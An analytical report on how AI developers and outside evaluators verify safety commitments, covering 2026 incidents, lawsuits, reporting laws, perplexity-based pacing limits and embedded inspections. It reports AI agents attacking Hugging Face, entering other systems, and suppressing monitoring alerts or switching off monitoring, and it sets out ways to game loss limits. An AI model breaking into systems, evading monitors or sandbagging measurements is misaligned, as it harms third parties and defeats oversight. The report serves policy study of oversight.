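One indicator covers whether independent experts had meaningful access to test a model's safety before its public release. The 2026 survey also included questions about each evaluator's financial and other ties to the company. Another indicator covers whether outsiders check the quality of the company's own tests. The expert graders gave each company a single grade for risk assessment, not one for each indicator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, and four of the other six companies failed.

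External testing before public release may still come months after staff start using a model. The index addresses this gap by advising OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after", which is very close to what B promised A.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also struggles to distinguish companies that do little about safety from those that disclose little about it. It does not grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose how much they spend. A few of its indicators are only loosely related to safety practice. For example, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled.

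### A good score and a bad summer

All three studies depend mostly on what companies choose to say about themselves. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, though with only a C+. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month, after the index's experts had finished collecting evidence. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A rival who had read everything OpenAI published by June would probably not have learned about this gap.

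The indices are more useful for showing what a company has left out, because readers can see which questions on a fixed list it did not answer. Experiments in which readers failed to notice withheld results suggest this remedy. Asking can also lead companies to disclose more. In the transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because they were asked.

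### Incidents that reached other people's computers

In 2026 several developers learned that their AI agents had entered or interfered with outside systems, mostly during testing. The table lists the main cases. Where the exact date is unclear, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| What happened | When | Developer knew | Public knew | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | The victim, then OpenAI |
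| Anthropic models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites | Summer | By late September | Late September | OpenAI, after a review |
| OpenAI models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | June | By 16 November | By 16 November | California's complaint describes it |
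| Meta's AI entered systems it should not have | By 16 November | By 16 November | By 16 November | Meta |

The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure, and NPR mentioned Meta's. The American websites belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Australian allegation appears in IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

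Even an honest developer can't report conduct it hasn't noticed, and in the Hugging Face case most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and one more day to tell the public. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI reached that conclusion.

Anthropic's earliest case did not become public for at least three months. Anthropic disclosed it nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so the events at OpenAI may have prompted Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI found the contacts with American government websites during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. If developers find old incidents whenever they look for them, they have probably missed others.

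These cases are also the kind most likely to become known. An agent that enters another organisation's computers leaves traces there, and the victim has good reason to investigate. If B's engineers use an untested model and nothing goes wrong, there is no victim and perhaps nothing unusual in the logs. Three months is therefore a poor guide to how long a skipped test might stay hidden.

### Why known cases can't be scaled up

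Suppose a company knows of 80 incidents. If its monitoring catches 90 percent of all incidents, there were about 89 in total, and about 9 remain hidden. If it catches 20 percent, there were 400, and 320 remain hidden. Estimating the number of hidden incidents therefore requires an estimate of what share the monitoring catches, as well as the number of known incidents.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by sampling it twice, and a similar method could estimate how many incidents a company has had. Suppose outside researchers find ten incidents on their own, and eight are already on the company's list of 80. This suggests the company catches 80 percent of incidents, so the total would be about 100. But the method works only if the two searches are independent and every incident is equally easy to find. Outsiders mostly find incidents that affected outside systems, and the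 company is likely to hear about those too. The overlap would then make the company's monitoring look better than it is, and the estimated total would be too low.

Known delays are misleading in a similar way, because incidents that take long to become public are missing from the data. Suppose ten incidents happen each month from January to June, and half of each month's incidents become public after one month and half after nine. At the end of July, an observer would know of 30 incidents, all disclosed within a month, and might conclude that developers report promptly. The other 30 would only start to appear in October, and the average delay across all 60 would be five months.

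A higher count of reported incidents can be a good sign, because a developer that monitors its agents closely and records every minor escape will report more than one that hardly looks. Ranking companies by known incidents would penalize the more careful ones and give every company a reason to monitor less closely.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". NPR reports that the state claims this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

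AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Without the date and severity of each incident, we can't tell whether OpenAI was more careless than its rivals or just counted more carefully.

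The 31-page complaint claims that OpenAI competed unfairly, partly by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing. It also claims that the testing amounted to a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or many people. Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

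OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. In October OpenAI also voluntarily reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The complaint now cites this against the company, which may make other developers less willing to disclose such facts.

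No court has ruled on the claims. But if OpenAI did give the state a higher figure than it gave the public, an investigator with a subpoena learned something OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. A learned it too, but only as a total and only because the state decided to sue.

The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, recover profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would pay at most $200,000, which would hardly deter a frontier developer. But the court could count many more violations, and complying with an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than the penalties.

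Like California, a coalition of 15 states is pressing OpenAI, demanding transparency over the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the clearest example of a law requiring frontier developers to disclose safety information. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with it. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect.

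| Rule | What the developer must report | Who receives it | What rivals see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its safety framework and a report on each new model it deploys | The public | Everything except redactions |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable public authority | An anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 |
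| SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The Office of Emergency Services | Nothing directly |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened | New York State | No right to see individual reports |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, without undue delay; the code allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | No right to see individual reports |
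| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used for training | The public | The whole summary |

The summaries of risk from internal use are the most relevant to B's promise because they may cover models that no outsider has seen. But B writes these summaries itself, and A does not receive them. SB 53 exempts the summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests. In the documents it publishes, B may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

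SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives A somewhat more reason to believe what B publishes. But the state would still have to discover that a statement was false, and the law does not require B to hire an outside auditor, only to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. The EU code goes further and asks its signatories to use independent evaluators for the most capable models, with some exceptions.

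The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception can count without injury, but only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report an attack that only broke into another company's computers. The European code covers serious cyberattacks more directly, but the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a research model that a company never releases.

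None of these deadlines would have revealed the Hugging Face attack sooner. They all start when the developer discovers an incident or establishes what happened, so OpenAI's delay in identifying its own agents would have been lawful under every rule in the table. A reporting duty without a duty to monitor can discourage monitoring, for the same reason that a duty to publish test results can discourage testing.

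Wan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also requires little public disclosure from model developers beyond the summary of training data. Seven of the 13 companies they scored had fully signed the code, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, CBS News reports.

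### Protection for employees who speak up

A whistleblower can reveal what a company hasn't noticed or doesn't want to report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the EU, general whistleblower rules now protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

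SB 53's new protection covers employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who saw colleagues use an untested model might fall outside it and have to rely on California's general labour law. The protection also wouldn't help if the engineer reported a broken promise to A and the breach created no serious danger and broke no law.

A written policy may not be enough to make staff feel safe reporting concerns. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but says the company undermines it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of Meta. Even where SB 53's protections work, they cover reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but not reports made directly to another developer.

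## Self-reported progress: can rivals compare their pace?

A can learn very little from incident reports and safety frameworks about how fast B's models are improving. If A and B signed a pacing agreement, they would need a quantity that both can measure and neither can easily misstate. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

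### A limit on how well a model predicts

Log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it has not trained on. If the model gave a probability of p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 80 percent, then 50, then 25. The losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 0.77. A lower loss means better predictions.

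OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that Pachocki does not name. He associates GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation, GPT-4 with useful step-by-step reasoning, and the 0.76 model with groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

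He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He doesn't say what the first limit should be. Whether competitors may lawfully agree on one is a separate question.

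Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary tests because the tests soon become too easy for models, while loss has remained informative for years. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the resulting models. A limit on loss would apply no matter how much of the research AI had done.

He admits that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Publishing them may reduce safety as well as commercial advantage, because in the race models, two developers that discover they are nearly level can have a stronger reason to cut precautions.

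### One predictor, two scores

Loss per token depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a test text of 12 million bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter) add up to 2.28 million. With four bytes per token, the text has 3 million tokens and the average loss per token is 0.76. If another developer uses three bytes per token, the text has 4 million tokens and an equally good model averages 0.57. If the limit were 0.70, only one developer would have broken it, though their models predict the text equally well. With five bytes per token, the average would be 0.95, between the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

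Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves this problem. Both versions then have a loss of 0.19 per byte, or about 0.27 in bits per byte, the unit researchers normally use. In June, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) already reported bits per byte for an earlier model.

In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in how the company split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer on average, the curve understates how much the later models improved.

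Even with a common unit, the score depends on the text used for the test. OpenAI used its own internal code, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot kept out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, but he concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the code, but if OpenAI published it, rivals could read its software and train their models on the test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

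### What Microsoft and Anthropic published

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to his statement, which thezvi reproduces, the numbers are comparable because Microsoft tested its model on OpenAI's own evaluation text, with OpenAI's permission, and both companies split text into tokens in the same way.

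Suleyman calls this access a special case. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes Microsoft as a shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud partner, with a licence to its technology until 2032. Few rivals would share their internal code so readily. Microsoft's figure is comparable with OpenAI's, but Microsoft reported it itself and nobody independent has confirmed it. For wider comparisons, Suleyman suggests using bits per byte and different test texts.

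A neutral assessor could hold such a text and run each company's model in a sealed chip like those Schnabl and colleagues tested. The chip could release a single word, "above" or "below", so A would learn whether B had crossed the limit but not exactly how good B's model was.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which its chief science officer published the company's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. Each company could therefore see whether the other was speeding up, but not which of them was ahead.

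That might be enough for a first agreement. Mowshowitz argues that the change in loss from one of a company's models to the next matters most at first. A and B could, for instance, each promise not to lower their own loss by more than 5 percent in six months. As long as B kept the same tokens and test text, the length of its tokens would not affect that percentage. The choice of text would still affect it, because a company could pick text on which its models improve slowly.

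When OpenAI's essay appeared, Hindustan Times reported that no figures from other labs were available. Microsoft and Anthropic have since published some, and Mowshowitz has called on Google and other developers to do the same.

### Stronger models with the same loss

Pachocki acknowledges that loss misses advances outside pretraining, above all the gains from reasoning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

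| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the score also rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

Anthropic is a competitor and scored these models itself, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, gives o1 and o3 similar scores of about 143 and 147. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in OpenAI's chart, where loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This is a serious weakness in a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a faulty grader can teach a model to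 optimise for scores.

It is also hard to know how far apart successive limits should be. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove about 15 percent of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38 percent. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest possible loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a step that reduced loss only slightly could be the most dangerous one.

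### How to look slower than you are

Developers currently have reason to boast about a low loss. Under a limit, they would want their loss to look high, and it is much easier to make a good model look bad than the reverse.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text. Suppose 1 percent of the test's tokens contain a Z, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each of those tokens is then 20.7 instead of, say, 0.7, and the model's overall loss rises from 0.70 to 0.90, about the level of GPT-4. An inspector would notice that the model never used Z, but B could choose a gap that is harder to detect.

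Larsen and colleagues still think it would be good if developers trained no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They rank this below other ways of pacing AI, but they think a limit on perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

B could also report an honest figure for a model that isn't its best. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model from November. Anthropic's includes three, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's November model did markedly better on the company's capability measure than its strongest released model, Fable 5.2. Outsiders learned these models' scores because the companies chose to include them, and cannot tell whether either chart is complete. To rule out a better model that B had left off, inspectors would have to count B's chips and check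 its training records.

### Compute, automation and outside tests

Other measures of pace have different weaknesses:

| Measure | Who measures it | Who could check it | How a developer could misstate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Inspectors with chip and training records; cloud hosts, roughly | Split one run into several, or leave out later training |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Anthropic | An embedded evaluator who can see work records and question staff | Count work as human-led when AI made the main decisions |
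| Outside capability tests | An independent tester | Other testers with access to the same model | Withhold its best model, or limit what the model shows |

Compute leaves the most physical evidence. Exame reports that Microsoft pretrained the model it calls MAI-Base-2, apparently the one Suleyman tested, on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days. An inspector could compare that total of 608,000 chip-days with purchase records and electricity use.

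But recent models show that compute is only a rough guide to capability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company that trained only models using so little compute would fall outside California's SB 53. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A limit on loss would at least account for better pretraining methods, which a limit on compute does not.

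Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its own models lead. It is the measure closest to the fear behind pacing, that AI will build its successors with nobody in control. It is also the hardest for a rival to interpret, because somebody has to decide what counts as leading. If AI leads 40 of a company's 100 research tasks, but those tasks account for only 10 percent of the hours worked, the company could honestly report 40 percent by counting tasks or 10 percent by counting hours. It could also lower the figure by having an engineer formally approve each decision. Even if companies A and B had equally capable models, their scores could differ because A had reorganised its research around AI and B had not.

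Kaplan would track AI's contribution to research as one of several measures. According to IT之家, he also wants tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors on site, and a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model to build the next. Amodei likewise prefers capability thresholds to compute limits, and wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for them.

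Of these measures, only outside tests do not start with the developer's own figures, and they capture gains from reasoning as well as pretraining. But they are too imprecise to measure small differences in pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It puts GPT-5.2 at 152, with a likely range of 149 to 157, which covers about seven months of progress at that rate.

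The pauses companies have announced are much shorter. In November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Capability tests could hardly settle the matter, because at 14 points a year, six weeks of progress comes to about 1.6 points. The best evidence would come from someone inside Anthropic who had seen the training schedule before and after it changed.

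## Case reports: outside inspectors inside AI companies

A few outsiders have now seen training records, unreleased models and internal discussions that a rival developer would never see. The main inspections so far show how much access developers grant in practice, and how much of what an inspector learns reaches anyone else. None of them set out to check the promise A and B made, to test every model before staff start using it.

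### Two rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house tests on each other's public models, and both published their results in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic's testers examined whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. They judged two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, broadly aligned, meaning the models mostly behaved as intended. The testers used simulated settings and disabled some of the models' usual safeguards, so customers might have seen different behaviour.

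A rival has the expertise to test a company's models, and the company can't have prepared them for tests it has never seen. But when two companies test each other, each has a reason to go easy on the other. Because the models that Anthropic and OpenAI tested were already public, neither company had to show its competitor anything unreleased. Anthropic could not learn from the results when OpenAI had tested o3, or which newer models OpenAI's staff were using by then.

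### Internal models at four companies

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI. Four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

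METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one model just before launch, and designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals. This approach suits A's problem better than a launch review.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR relied on the companies for much of what it knew about internal use. If one of them had withheld a more capable model, METR would probably have had few ways to notice.

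### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but, according to Reuters, spent six over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

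If the researchers had kept to their original two days, they would have worked from a less complete record. Even when nobody is hiding information, inspectors need time to find out what is missing.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An assessor might therefore soften a report without being paid or threatened, because it wants inspections to continue.

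### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices, which never left the premises.

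They found several new weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. That is a good result for two people working for three weeks, and it suggests a longer search might have found more. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They had examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the results described a version at least three months old when they became public on 22 October.

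OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose whether it had. Readers therefore could not know whether anything was missing, which is worse than an ordinary redaction, where a visible gap at least gives them reason to be suspicious. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

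### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August, the day after the OpenAI pilot ended, until 29 October. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own capability index, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very unsure of this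 figure. In informal polls, some staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A pacing agreement would need someone other than the developer to supply figures like these. Including internal models also changes the figures. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

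An outsider could also compare the results with Anthropic's written commitments. Based on the report and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had apparently already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

But the public report omits most of the evidence METR found most useful, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also published a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were better than those in the OpenAI pilot, but METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment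 more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also serious, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR was investigating.

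The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and the team's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail. Another team might have reached a different answer from the same evidence, but no other team has access to it.

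### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, about 16 times the working time that METR and Redwood had for their pilot.

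Anthropic announced in September that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. In October the two companies were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. The table also draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Slack is the messaging system OpenAI's staff use.

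| Assessor | Scope | Access to staff and messages | What the company may redact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; no Slack | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Depends on the assessment; no Slack | Confidential information | Its findings |
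| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Depends on the assessment; no Slack | Confidential information | Its findings |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Depends on the assessment; no Slack | Confidential information | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Faculty's terms unsettled in October | Unsettled in October | Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports | Reports that Anthropic has approved |

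These assessors have some freedom within limits OpenAI has agreed to. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the selected training run. Apollo's access covers particular claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property.

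Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is closest to B's promise because it concerns models that staff already use. But even if Apollo confirmed it, A would not know whether OpenAI had finished its tests before staff began using those models.

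### How Apollo can use what employees tell it

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about conversations with staff. Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that OpenAI turned off a monitoring tool for a week.

1. Apollo can't publish this just because the employee said it.
2. Apollo can look for independent evidence, such as a week-long gap in the tool's logs. If it can establish the fact that way, it can publish it, subject to redaction.
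3. Otherwise, Apollo needs a formal attestation, in which OpenAI itself confirms the information.
4. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish the finding.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it still can't publish what the employee said.

Such a rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong, and a company can fairly object to an official report based on an engineer's casual, half-remembered remark. An attestation also puts the company on record, so it can't later blame a confused employee if the statement is false.

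Readers may struggle to interpret a refusal, though. Suppose that half the statements Apollo asks about are damaging, and that OpenAI declines to confirm 60 percent of the damaging ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. A statement OpenAI won't confirm then has an 86 percent chance of being damaging. If OpenAI declined 60 percent of both kinds, readers would learn nothing from a refusal, so a company with something to hide would benefit from refusing often. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

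Asking for an attestation might also expose the source. If only three people knew about the monitoring tool, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it.

### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

In September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the November terms were much narrower. She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what an assessor has overlooked.

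Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the partners credible, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which has no provision on employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but he worries that OpenAI mentioned the accord and left out Altman's promise because the company was retreating from that promise.

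OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for key safety claims.

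The critics are right about the wording, since employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. To establish when B tested five known models, an assessor mostly needs the test records and access logs, so narrow access might be enough if those records are complete. But finding out whether B has a sixth model requires noticing things the assessor didn't know to ask about, and chance conversations and internal messages would be very useful for that.

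### Could assessors carry secrets to a rival?

Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators can publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that assessors would take what they learned to competitors. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. Yet according to these people, both companies still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

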